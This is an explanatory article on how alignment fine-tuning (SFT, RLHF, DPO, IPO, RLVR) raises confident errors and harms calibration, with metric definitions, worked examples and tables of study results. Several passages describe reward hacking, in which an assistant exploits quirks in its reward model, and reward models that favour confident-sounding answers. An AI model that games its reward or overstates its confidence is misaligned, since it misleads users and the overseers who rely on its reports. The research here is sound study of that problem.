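# Over-fitting to alignment tasks in fine-tuning: effects on hallucination and confidence calibration

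## How models are aligned, and how hallucination and calibration are measured

Alignment fine-tuning turns a language model that only continues text into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. It works well enough that nearly every public chatbot has gone through it, but it has side effects. A fine-tuned model may get facts wrong that it used to get right, assign near-certainty to false answers, or do worse at tasks the training didn't cover. This is over-fitting to the alignment task, in which the model improves at the behaviour in its training data and gets worse at something else.

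Few researchers doubt that this can happen, but they disagree about why. The disagreement is harder to settle because studies use the same few terms for different measurements, so two results can seem to contradict each other when both are true.

### From base model to assistant

A language model is first pretrained on an enormous body of text. At each point in the text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training lowers the model's loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is about 0.1 if that probability was 0.9, and about 2.3 if it was 0.1. If a phrase continues one way in 70% of cases and another way in 30%, the model gets the lowest average loss by assigning probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Putting all the probability on the more common continuation gives a higher loss. Pretraining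 therefore rewards accurate probabilities. The result is a base model, which has a great deal of knowledge but no particular tendency to answer questions.

Post-training, which covers everything after pretraining, usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People write example responses, and the model trains to reproduce them token by token. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced the InstructGPT models, describes a standard version. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations, using about 13,000 prompts. SFT rewards resemblance to the demonstration, so if the demonstration contains a fact the model never learned, training pushes the model to produce it anyway.

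Preference optimisation works from comparisons instead. Ouyang and colleagues showed contractors between four and nine responses to the same prompt and asked for a ranking. From the rankings they trained a reward model, which is a language model that outputs a single score for a response where it would normally output text. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) gives the usual loss, for a prompt x with a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻:

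loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

Here r is the score, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, which turns the gap between two scores into the probability that a person would pick y⁺. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. The score tracks what people chose, so if raters overlook confident mistakes, the reward model learns to score them highly.

Reinforcement learning comes next. The model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusts the model so that high-scoring responses become likelier. With nothing to hold it back, this process can drift towards odd text that happens to score well. Hence the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Leaving aside an optional extra term, Ouyang and colleagues maximise

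r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) )

where π is the probability that the model in training gives to the response, and π_SFT is the probability that a frozen copy of the SFT model gives to it. If training has made a response eight times as likely as it was, that response carries a charge of about 2.1β, and its reward has to cover the charge for the change to be worth making. β sets the price.

The penalty gives only limited protection. It measures divergence from the SFT model, so it does nothing to undo damage that SFT has already done. Training also computes it only on the prompts in its own dataset, so it does not include changes in the model's answers on unrelated subjects.

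Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same goal but trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces human judgement with automatic checks on tasks that allow them, such as comparing a maths result with the key or running code against its tests. It rewards a correct final answer but usually gives no reward for admitting ignorance. Some models go through SFT, DPO and RLVR in turn. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) follows one Llama 3.1 lineage from the base model through all three stages.

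### Three things called hallucination

In ordinary use, a hallucination is a falsehood that a model states as fact. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) formally defines it as any response outside the set of acceptable answers to a query. This definition is very broad. Taken literally, as Li and colleagues concede, it counts a correct answer in unexpected wording as a hallucination, and it also covers ignored instructions and faulty logic. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) limits the term to plausible falsehoods. In its opening example, the researchers asked an open-source model for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts.

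Some studies measure whether a source supports the model's output, rather than whether the output is true. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, call an output an intrinsic hallucination when it contradicts the source document, and an extrinsic one when it adds something the source cannot confirm, even if the addition is true. Models can score better on this sort of measure after alignment training. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3, on tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only what is in the input. Claims that alignment reduces hallucination may well refer to results like this, which provide little evidence about questions the model must answer from memory.

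*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman et al., 2026) uses a much narrower definition, counting a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model answered the same question correctly before fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the model is given each question under several different prompts, and only the questions it answers correctly every time are kept. This isolates the damage done by fine-tuning because it excludes gaps in knowledge left over from pretraining. However, the measure cannot detect whether the model has started to make up answers to questions it could never answer correctly.

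Such a failure is usually called factual forgetting, though the term slightly overstates what is measured. A wrong answer after fine-tuning shows that the model failed to produce a fact, but not whether it has lost that fact. In controlled experiments with small sets of facts, *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) found that recall of old facts can collapse while a model learns new ones and then recover, even though the old facts never reappear in training.

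Huang and colleagues study confident errors, meaning wrong answers to which the model assigns a probability of 0.95 or more. They set the threshold this high because a system can send an answer with a probability of 0.40 to a person for checking, but would accept a false answer at 0.97 without a check.

Fine-tuning can increase errors under one of these definitions without increasing them under another. Suppose a base model names Canberra as the capital of Australia, and after fine-tuning it answers Sydney with probability 0.6. The new answer is a false statement and a case of factual forgetting, but not a confident error. Now suppose both versions invent a birthday for an obscure chemist, the base model with probability 0.2 and the fine-tuned model with probability 0.97. Fine-tuning has introduced a confident error, although the number of false statements is unchanged and the model has forgotten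 nothing.

### Calibration and how to score it

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues use the old comparison with a weather forecaster: on the days when the forecast gives a 70% chance of rain, it should rain about 70% of the time. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, state the standard version for classifiers. Take the answer to which the model gives the highest probability, and call that probability its confidence. Then, for every value c,

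P(answer is right | confidence = c) = c

Few answers share exactly the same confidence, so in practice researchers sort the answers into bins, often ten of them, each covering a tenth of the scale. The expected calibration error (ECE) compares confidence with accuracy inside each bin and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × | accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ |

where nₘ is the number of answers in bin m and N is the total. The Brier score skips the bins. It takes each answer's confidence f, compares it with the outcome o (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong), and averages the squared differences:

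Brier = (1/N) Σᵢ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

Lower is better for both.

Suppose model A answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers with 95% confidence and gets 45 of them (75%) right, a gap of 0.20. It gives the other 40 with 55% confidence and gets 22 (55%) right, so there is no gap. Weighting each gap by its share of the answers gives an ECE of 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12. Model B answers the same questions with 99% confidence every time and gets 80 right. It makes 20 errors to model A's 33, but its ECE is higher, at 0.99 − 0.80 = 0.19.

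| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 33 | 20 |
| ECE | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| Brier score | 0.236 | 0.196 |
| Errors at 95% confidence or more | 15 | 20 |

Which model hallucinates more depends on the measure. B has the worse ECE and more confident errors, while A has more errors overall and the worse Brier score, because the Brier score penalizes errors as well as overconfidence. The count of confident errors can mislead, since a model can have many of them partly because it is confident about everything, including the many things it gets right. Only 60 of A's answers reach the 95% line and a quarter of those are wrong, whereas all of B's reach it and a fifth are wrong.

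Real models behave as B does. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open models with their instruction-tuned versions on MMLU, a large set of four-option exam questions. Google's 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 went from 49% to 58% accuracy after instruction tuning when prompted in its usual chat format, and its ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.42. Across the six models, instruction tuning alone raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points and ECE by about 0.13.

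Kalai and colleagues argue that the pretraining loss should make a base model calibrated, even though nobody trained it specifically for calibration. If the model were systematically overconfident when it assigned probabilities above some threshold, scaling all of those probabilities down slightly would lower the loss. Because training minimizes the loss, a well-trained base model shouldn't still be improvable by such a simple adjustment.

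Nakkiran and colleagues extend the argument from tokens to meanings. If a model assigns 70% probability to its top answer but is right only 60% of the time, it could lower its loss by shifting probability away from every wording of that answer. It can do this only if it can predict its answer before generating the first word. The theory therefore predicts calibration when a base model answers directly, but not when it reasons step by step. Their experimental results match these predictions. However, they fully prove only one of the three steps in the argument and have weaker theorems for the other two.

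Preference optimisation and RLVR train on a different objective, and nothing in this argument says that calibration will survive them.

### Reading a model's confidence

All of this assumes that a model comes with a confidence attached. It doesn't, quite, and researchers have three main ways of getting one.

The most direct measure of a model's confidence is the probability it assigns to its answer. On a multiple-choice question, this is the probability of the letter A, B, C or D. For a free-text answer, the token probabilities have to be combined, and the method affects the result. Huang and colleagues take the geometric mean, which is 0.956 for a three-token answer with probabilities 0.99, 0.98 and 0.90. That is high enough to count as a confident error if the answer is wrong, although the probability of the whole answer is only 0.87.

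Confidence is also hard to measure because the probability of a single answer is split among different wordings, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". Nakkiran and colleagues therefore sample many responses, group those that mean the same thing, and use the largest group's share of the responses as the confidence.

A second method is to show the model a question with an answer and ask whether the answer is true. The probability the model assigns to "true" is its confidence, known as P(True). The third method is verbalised confidence, in which the model outputs a percentage or a phrase on a scale from "very low" to "very high".

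The three confidence measures can give very different ECEs. For the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) in its chat format, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues got an ECE on MMLU of 0.11 from answer probabilities, 0.11 from P(True) and 0.41 from stated percentages. They also scored the model's confidence in all four options, whereas Huang and colleagues scored only its confidence in the answer given. Comparing ECEs across papers therefore requires checking how each was computed.

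Calibration scores also do not measure whether confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure of this is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Model A above scores 0.61, while Model B scores 0.5 because it gives every answer the same confidence.

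If an engineer lowers B's confidence from 99% to 80% on every answer, its ECE drops to zero, but its confidence is still useless for deciding which answers to check. A model that gives every right answer 99% and every wrong one 97% has the opposite problem, because it ranks its answers perfectly but is badly calibrated. This model is much easier to repair than B, since a simple rescaling can correct its confidence values while keeping their order. Rescaling can't rank B's answers, because they all have the same confidence.

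A model can have a low ECE without having learned anything useful. In one experiment in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), training on the calibration term alone drove a model towards random guessing, with an ECE near zero and 25% accuracy.

Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning varies when a model answers the same question several times. Huang and colleagues report that it separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.78 in base models but only 0.51 in instruction-tuned models. Rescaling semantic entropy would not improve its ranking of answers, though another signal from the same model might still separate right from wrong.

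### What over-fitting means here

In textbooks, over-fitting means that the loss on the training examples keeps falling while the loss on held-out examples of the same kind rises. Ouyang and colleagues saw this during SFT, when the held-out loss rose after one pass through the data. They still trained for 16 passes because the reward model's scores and the human ratings, which mattered more to them, kept improving.

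For alignment, over-fitting matters in a broader sense, in which a model improves at the trained behaviour but loses accuracy, calibration or ability outside the training data. The textbook test can miss this entirely because its held-out examples are prompts of the same kind as those used in training. A model may do very well on them while its answers to trivia questions get worse.

Over-fitting in the broad sense can include factual forgetting, but each can occur without the other. Fine-tuning a model on facts about a company's products can cause forgetting, even though the training has no alignment goal. A model can also become severely overconfident without forgetting anything.

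An assistant can also learn to exploit flaws in its reward model. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) tested for this in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They split their preference data in half and trained a separate reward model on each half, then trained an assistant against one reward model while also scoring it with the other. The two scores agreed well up to about 150,000 training samples. Beyond that point, the score from the reward model used in training was higher, which means the assistant had begun to exploit that model's quirks. Better preference data would help with this problem, but it wouldn't obviously restore a forgotten fact such as the name of a capital city.

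In the same experiments, the gain in reward was roughly proportional to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model for much of training. Doubling the gain therefore took about four times the divergence, and later improvements moved the model further than earlier ones of the same size.

### The alignment tax, 2021 to 2023

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), an early paper from the AI company Anthropic, used the term "alignment tax" for the ability a model loses when it is made to behave well. The first intervention it tested was a prompt containing 4,600 words of example conversations, placed before the user's text. Small models did worse on language and coding tests with the prompt, while large models did about as well as without it. The paper also defined an aligned assistant as helpful, honest and harmless.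 It counted calibration as part of honesty, meaning that a model that claims 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time, but it measured the alignment tax by test scores.

In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning imposed an alignment tax, making their models worse than GPT-3 at reading comprehension, choosing sensible sentence endings and translating French into English. Mixing pretraining text into the training removed much of the decline. Bai and colleagues reported severe taxes in small models but "alignment bonuses" in models of 13 and 52 billion parameters, which beat their base versions when tested without examples in the prompt. They answered the question of whether alignment compromises ability in large models with "an almost-categorical no". Their large models failed to improve on only one benchmark, TriviaQA, which tests recall of facts.

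OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 includes two calibration plots, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, comparing the model's confidence with its accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Before reinforcement learning, the points lie close to the diagonal, where confidence equals accuracy. Afterwards, they lie well away from it. GPT-4's average score across a set of exams barely changed over the same training, from 73.7% to 74.0%, so the exam results alone show no alignment tax. The plots cover only the start and end of post-training, so they don't show which stage made calibration worse. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) lists overconfidence as a form of alignment tax.

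## The view that preference training itself makes models overconfident

One view is that preference optimisation made GPT-4's calibration worse. It trains a model to favour one response over another without limiting how strongly, so the model keeps assigning more probability to the preferred response. The model then does the same with factual questions, concentrating probability on one answer that may be wrong.

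Huang and colleagues make the fullest case for this view. They asked the base and finished assistant versions of five open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, the same 22,267 factual questions. Just over half the questions came from PopQA, which covers many obscure people and places, and the rest came from TriviaQA.

| Model | Confident errors, base → aligned | Increase | Share of confident answers that are wrong | ECE |
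|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 → 1,366 | 14× | 4% → 25% | 0.097 → 0.378 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 → 1,768 | 35× | 3% → 26% | 0.042 → 0.400 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 → 596 | 16× | 3% → 11% | 0.018 → 0.262 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 → 560 | 10× | 3% → 11% | 0.017 → 0.264 |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 → 2,061 | 20× | 4% → 23% | 0.066 → 0.371 |

The raw counts overstate the damage a little, because the aligned models also gave about two to three and a half times as many confident right answers as the base models. But the share of confident answers that were wrong still rose steeply. If a program had accepted every answer with a probability of 0.95 or more, about one in 30 of the answers it accepted from the base models would have been false, compared with between one in nine and one in four from the aligned models.

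Two annotators checked 500 of the confident errors and confirmed that 493 were real mistakes rather than grading errors. In one case, Qwen3-8B named Saskatoon as the capital of Saskatchewan with probability 0.987 (the capital is Regina). The researchers also sampled ten new answers to the same questions with some randomness, and the aligned Mistral-7B repeated the same false answer 68% of the time.

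The chat format might have caused the rise, since only the assistants answered in it. Huang and colleagues therefore gave three aligned models a bare question with no chat formatting. Confident errors fell, but the aligned models still made 4.1 times as many as the base model for Qwen3-8B, 6.0 times as many for Llama 3 8B and 13.7 times as many for Mistral-7B. Unlike the bare prompt, the base models' prompt included two worked examples. Two examples seem unlikely to explain a gap of that size, and most of it probably comes from the models' weights.

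The exact size of the effect is less certain because the paper's accuracy figures contradict each other, and ECE depends on accuracy. In the main comparison, alignment lowered accuracy by 8 to 11 percentage points. In the breakdown by dataset, it raised accuracy by 9 to 15 points for the same models. Confident errors increase in both sets of figures, though for Qwen3-8B the increase is 10-fold in one and 35-fold in the other.

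### Which stage adds the errors

Comparing a base model with a finished assistant measures the combined effect of all post-training stages. To separate them, Huang and colleagues counted confident errors at each stage of Tülu 3, an openly documented assistant built on Llama 3.1 8B. The count rose from 63 in the base model to 258 after SFT, 621 after DPO and 852 after RLVR. DPO added the most errors, but SFT produced the largest proportional increase, about fourfold, before the model had trained on any preference pairs.

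A second lineage, from Mistral-7B to an assistant called Zephyr, looks like better evidence against DPO. The counts are of little use here because the average wrong answer grew from 3 tokens to about 41, and the probabilities of filler words dominate the average. The researchers instead measured the gap between the two highest logits (the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities) at the first token of each answer. The gap was 1.59 in the base model, 1.47 after SFT and 3.85 after DPO.

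The first token of a 41-token reply often doesn't carry the answer. If it did, that result would nearly settle the question, but the model may only have become very sure that its sentence should begin with "The". Tülu's answers stay at about three tokens throughout, so its first-token gap is easier to interpret. That gap widens gradually at every stage, from 1.26 to 1.47, 1.78 and 2.02.

### A pull that never reaches zero

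The theoretical case starts from the DPO loss. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began with the usual reinforcement-learning objective, a reward minus β times the KL penalty. The model that maximises it has an exact form:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Here π_ref is the frozen reference model, usually the SFT model, and Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

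r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when two responses are compared. Putting this reward into the ordinary reward-model loss gives the DPO loss, with no reward model left in it:

loss = −log σ(βΔ)

Δ = log( π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x) )

Δ is the margin. It starts at zero and grows as training makes the preferred response y⁺ likelier relative to the rejected response y⁻. The gradient, which determines each training step, is

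∇loss = −β σ(−βΔ) · [ ∇log π(y⁺|x) − ∇log π(y⁻|x) ]

Gradient descent on the DPO loss makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely. The factor σ(−βΔ) determines how much each pair contributes to the update. Rafailov and colleagues valued this factor because it gives less weight to pairs the model already orders correctly, and training without it could make the model degenerate.

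With β at 0.1, the factor is 0.5 at a margin of 0, 0.27 at a margin of 10 and 0.02 at a margin of 40. (A margin of 10 means that the ratio between the two probabilities has grown about 22,000-fold. Because a response's probability is a product over perhaps hundreds of tokens, small changes per token can produce a ratio this large.) The factor shrinks quickly but isn't zero at any finite margin, so for a single pair, a wider margin always lowers the loss, which has no minimum.

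Huang and colleagues base a theorem on this idea. Suppose a preference pair concerns someone the model has no information about, so the reference model gives both answers about the same tiny probability. Training then pushes the margin towards infinity. They argue that this also pushes the gap between the top token and the runner-up towards infinity, so the model becomes certain without having learned anything about the person.

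The first half of that claim follows from calculus, but the proof does not establish the second, because a model can widen the margin without becoming more confident in its top answer. If the rejected answer's probability drops from 0.01 to 0.0001, the margin grows by 4.6, but this frees less than 0.01 of probability, and the top answer need not receive any of it. The theorem also concerns pairs in the training data, whereas the overconfidence appears on trivia questions outside that data.

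In pretraining too, the pull towards the token that came next never reaches zero, because it is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. Base models are still fairly well calibrated, because the same phrase continues differently in different texts and the pulls balance. Preference data could balance in the same way. If 80% of raters prefer one response and the data include all their votes, the DPO loss is lowest where σ(βΔ) = 0.8, which gives a margin Δ of about 14 when β is 0.1. The effect of preference training on confidence therefore depends a lot on whether the data contain any disagreement.

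### Why the KL penalty fails to hold the model back

Preference datasets usually contain very little information about how widely a response is preferred, since they tend to record one vote per pair. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) explain the consequence in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. After one vote in its favor, a response that 80% of people prefer looks the same as one that everyone prefers. Even with three raters, all three would choose it about half the time.

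Because σ turns a difference in rewards into a preference probability, a probability of 1 requires an infinite difference. With an infinite difference, the formula for the best model gives the rejected response a probability of exactly zero, whatever the value of β. The KL penalty for moving away from the reference model is still in the objective, but it no longer affects the solution because a finite penalty can't outweigh an infinite reward.

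Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that a separately trained reward model reduces the problem. Real reward models underfit the preference data, so their scores stay finite and the KL penalty can counteract them. DPO trains no separate reward model, so it loses that protection. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) repeats the concern that DPO may be under-regularised and converge on a single response.

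The theoretical case rests on DPO's lack of a separate reward model, which makes it stronger against DPO than against preference optimisation in general. GPT-4's calibration also got worse after reinforcement learning from human feedback, but that method uses a reward model, so the lack of one can't explain the result.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed a replacement called identity preference optimisation (IPO). In the form given by *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, its loss is

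loss = ( βΔ − ½ )²

The IPO loss has a minimum at Δ = 1/(2β), which is 5 when β is 0.1. If Δ rises above that value, training pushes it back down. In toy problems with only a few possible responses, DPO over-fitted and IPO did not.

Results with language models have been less favorable. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) reports that accuracy on commonsense and mathematics tests fell markedly after both DPO and IPO training on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. The tests measured ability, not calibration, but the results suggest that a finite target for the training pairs does little to protect the model's behavior outside those pairs.

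### Where the probability goes

When training makes a rejected answer less likely, the other possible answers together become more likely. For example, if a model is choosing among four answers, A, B, C and D, one large training step that lowers the probability of D raises the combined probability of A, B and C.

| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.06 |
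| D (rejected) | 0.01 | 0.002 |

A's probability rose by 0.08, although D's could fall by only 0.01. The rest came from B and C, which nobody had rejected. The step raises the logit of every answer except D in proportion to its current probability, so A's logit rises most. When the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one, the weaker answers become less likely.

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this the squeezing effect. They use it to explain why running DPO for too long can make even the preferred responses less likely, as earlier researchers had noticed. If B is the preferred response in the example, DPO also raises B's probability, but this increase has to outweigh the decrease caused by pushing D down.

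Answer A gains probability because it was already the most likely answer, whether or not it is true, so confidence rises while accuracy stays the same. This seems to explain overconfidence better than the margin alone, because it accounts for how pushing down a bad answer can make a model more confident in an unrelated one.

The effect depends heavily on the data, however, and is strongest when the rejected answer was already unlikely. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle both images and text, calls such answers "easy negatives" and attributes the poorly controlled gradient to them rather than to preference optimisation as such. Rejected responses are more likely to be easy negatives if they were written by another model than by the model being trained. This may be part of why DPO tends to work better with on-policy data, a benefit that *Learning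 Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* also relates to its framework.

Related problems can occur in reinforcement learning. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model trains on responses it has just generated, and proposes a score to identify harmful tokens before each update.

### Collapse onto one option, and a repair

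*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* describes the outcome as preference collapse. A model has collapsed on a pair when it favours the preferred response by more than people do:

π(y⁺|x) / ( π(y⁺|x) + π(y⁻|x) ) > P( people prefer y⁺ to y⁻ )

If 70% of people prefer one of two responses but the model's probabilities for them split 99 to 1, the model has turned a mild preference into near-certainty. The paper argues that this overconfidence carries over to multiple-choice exam questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

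The proposed repair, calibration-aware fine-tuning, takes place after alignment and doesn't need earlier versions of the model. In its basic form, it is plain SFT on multiple-choice questions with their correct answers. A confident mistake has a high loss, so most of the correction falls on wrong answers. SFT quadrupled confident errors in the Tülu lineage, but here the training examples are of the same kind as the test questions, and the answers are known to be correct.

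A stronger version also trains on the question text and adds a calibration term. It sorts the questions into bins by confidence, calculates the accuracy in each bin, moves confidence towards that accuracy, and repeats.

The researchers tested both versions on four aligned models, using 3,000 training questions. The table gives ECE on test questions from the same three datasets. Temperature scaling, the usual low-compute fix, divides all the logits by one constant and leaves the model's choice of answer unchanged.

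| Model | After alignment | Temperature scaling | Basic version | Stronger version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu (Llama 3.1 8B) | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.090 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.047 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.099 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.098 |

The basic version of the repair raised Tülu's accuracy from 62% to 64%, and the stronger version raised it to 83%. Scores on chat benchmarks barely changed, so the repair seems to leave the alignment intact.

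The paper uses two regimes to explain the difference between the versions. The threshold between the regimes is the highest accuracy a model can have with an ECE of zero. A model below the threshold is in the calibratable regime and can become perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy. A model above it is in the non-calibratable regime and must keep some calibration error, because no model that accurate has an ECE of zero. On this account, aligned models start below the threshold, and the stronger version moves them above it.

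Nobody knows where the threshold lies for any real model, as the paper acknowledges. For ordinary ECE it may not exist, since a model that gives every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy has zero ECE, whatever that accuracy is. The measured trade-off is also narrower than it looks. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions outside the training data, Tülu scored 80% with either version, so the jump to 83% did not extend to those questions.

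Fine-tuning's advantage over temperature scaling also shrinks there. Tülu's ECE on ARC-Challenge was 0.069 after basic fine-tuning and 0.068 after temperature scaling, though fine-tuning did clearly better for Olmo 2 and Mistral.

These results are limited evidence about the cause because the researchers chose the four models for their poor calibration. They found that the official Llama 3.1 8B assistant was decently calibrated on multiple-choice questions, so preference optimisation evidently doesn't always leave a model badly calibrated on such questions. Huang and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.262 for an official Llama 3.1 8B assistant, but on free-text answers.

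### Reward models that favour stated confidence

Preference optimisation could also teach a model to sound sure. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied verbalised confidence in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*. To test reward models, they made two copies of a response and added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to one and "Confidence: 2" to the other. The scores were random, so they carried no information about quality.

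One popular reward model, ArmoRM, scored the confident copy higher in 2,884 cases and the unconfident copy higher in 89. Even for responses that people had rejected, it favoured the confident copy by 2,598 to 374. This bias often outweighed differences in quality. ArmoRM picked the better of two responses 92% of the time when neither had a confidence line, but only 41% of the time when the worse response had the high confidence score and the better one had the low score. A DPO-trained model used as a judge had a milder bias, favouring the confident copy of a rejected response 59% of the time.

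Leng and colleagues tried two corrections. The first fine-tunes the reward model on these doctored copies, so that it scores a good response higher with high confidence and a bad response higher with low confidence:

loss = −log σ( r(y⁺, high) − r(y⁺, low) ) − log σ( r(y⁻, low) − r(y⁻, high) )

The second leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score during reinforcement learning. It removes the confidence line, scores what is left as r̂, and compares that with a running average r̄ of recent scores:

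reward = r̂ + 2 · ( r̂ − r̄ ) · ( s − 0.5 )

where s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. If a response scores 1 point above average, stating 90% confidence earns it an extra 0.8. If it scores 1 point below average, the same claim costs it 0.8.

Both corrections reduce calibration error. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, Llama 3 8B had an ECE of 0.173 after ordinary PPO, 0.121 with the corrected reward model and 0.046 with the adjusted reward, at almost the same accuracy. On school maths problems with step-by-step reasoning, the figures were 0.257, 0.191 and 0.155. The AUROC on CommonsenseQA stayed between 0.56 and 0.58, so the model mostly became less overconfident, and its confidence did not get much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. A version for DPO improved this separation more on the maths problems, where it raised Mistral-7B's AUROC from 0.53 to 0.72.

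The evidence that the bias makes ordinary aligned models overconfident is mixed. Leng and colleagues write that PPO worsened calibration, but in their results for Llama 3 8B, ordinary PPO gave a lower ECE than the SFT model in 9 of 12 tests. For Mistral-7B, it gave a higher ECE in 8 of 12 tests, but never by more than 0.017.

However, when the training prompts asked the model to state its confidence and the reward model was left uncorrected, Llama's ECE was worse than the SFT model's in 9 of the 12 tests. This is expected, because a reward model can favour a confidence statement only if the response contains one. The mechanism is therefore real, but ordinary PPO prompts seem to trigger it only weakly. The paper's headline improvement on maths, a 6.4-point fall in ECE, is measured against training with the prompts that ask for confidence.

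### A cap on the margin

Huang and colleagues first tried five fixes that don't change the model's weights, such as asking it to review its answer or taking a vote among several samples. None removed more than 8.3% of confident errors while keeping at least 97% of the correct answers. Telling Qwen3-8B to answer "I do not know" unless it was sure removed 75% of its confident errors, but also removed about a third of its correct answers.

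They then changed the DPO loss so that the pull stops once the margin is large enough:

loss = −log σ( min( βΔ, M ) )

M = 3.8 · exp( −H / log V )

H is the entropy of the reference model's first token, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability, and V is the number of tokens in its vocabulary. The cap is 3.8 when the reference model is certain and H is zero. It falls as H rises, so training can't build as large a preference on subjects where the model is uncertain. Once βΔ reaches the cap, the gradient for that pair is exactly zero.

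In practice the cap hardly varies. The aligned Mistral-7B had an average first-token entropy of about 0.9 on the test questions, which gives a cap of about 3.5. In a trial on 2,000 questions, a fixed cap did nearly as well as an entropy-dependent one. It produced 142 confident errors, compared with 138 to 143 for nine entropy-dependent settings and 153 for standard DPO. Most of the benefit seems to come from having a cap, not from adjusting it to entropy.

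For the main test, they trained the aligned Mistral-7B on preference pairs for ten epochs, or passes through the data.

| Epoch | Confident errors, standard | Confident errors, capped | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, capped | ECE, standard | ECE, capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,630 | 1,591 | 47.6% | 47.6% | 0.282 | 0.279 |
| 3 | 1,890 | 1,612 | 46.8% | 47.5% | 0.324 | 0.291 |
| 8 | 2,409 | 1,559 | 43.8% | 47.6% | 0.391 | 0.332 |
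| 10 | 2,137 | 1,480 | 42.9% | 47.6% | 0.410 | 0.363 |

At epoch 8 the capped version made 35% fewer confident errors, and it kept its accuracy while standard DPO lost almost four points. This is convincing evidence that unlimited margins can do harm.

Calibration still got worse under the margin cap, with ECE rising from 0.279 to 0.363. Accuracy didn't change and there were fewer confident errors, so the model presumably grew more confident in answers below the 0.95 threshold.

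Ten epochs is also a stress test, and the results reveal little about shorter runs. The aligned Mistral-7B made 1,615 confident errors before this experiment. After one epoch of standard DPO on 3,000 pairs, it made 1,630 in one run and 1,641 in another. Raising β to 0.2 brought the count down to 1,595, while lowering it to 0.05 gave 1,701. The direction fits the theory, but these changes are tiny compared with the gap of more than 1,200 errors between Mistral's base model and its assistant. Knowing that the gradient never vanishes isn't enough to predict how much a training run will change the model. Tülu's DPO stage did add 363 confident errors, so a full-scale run can have a much larger effect than this small one.

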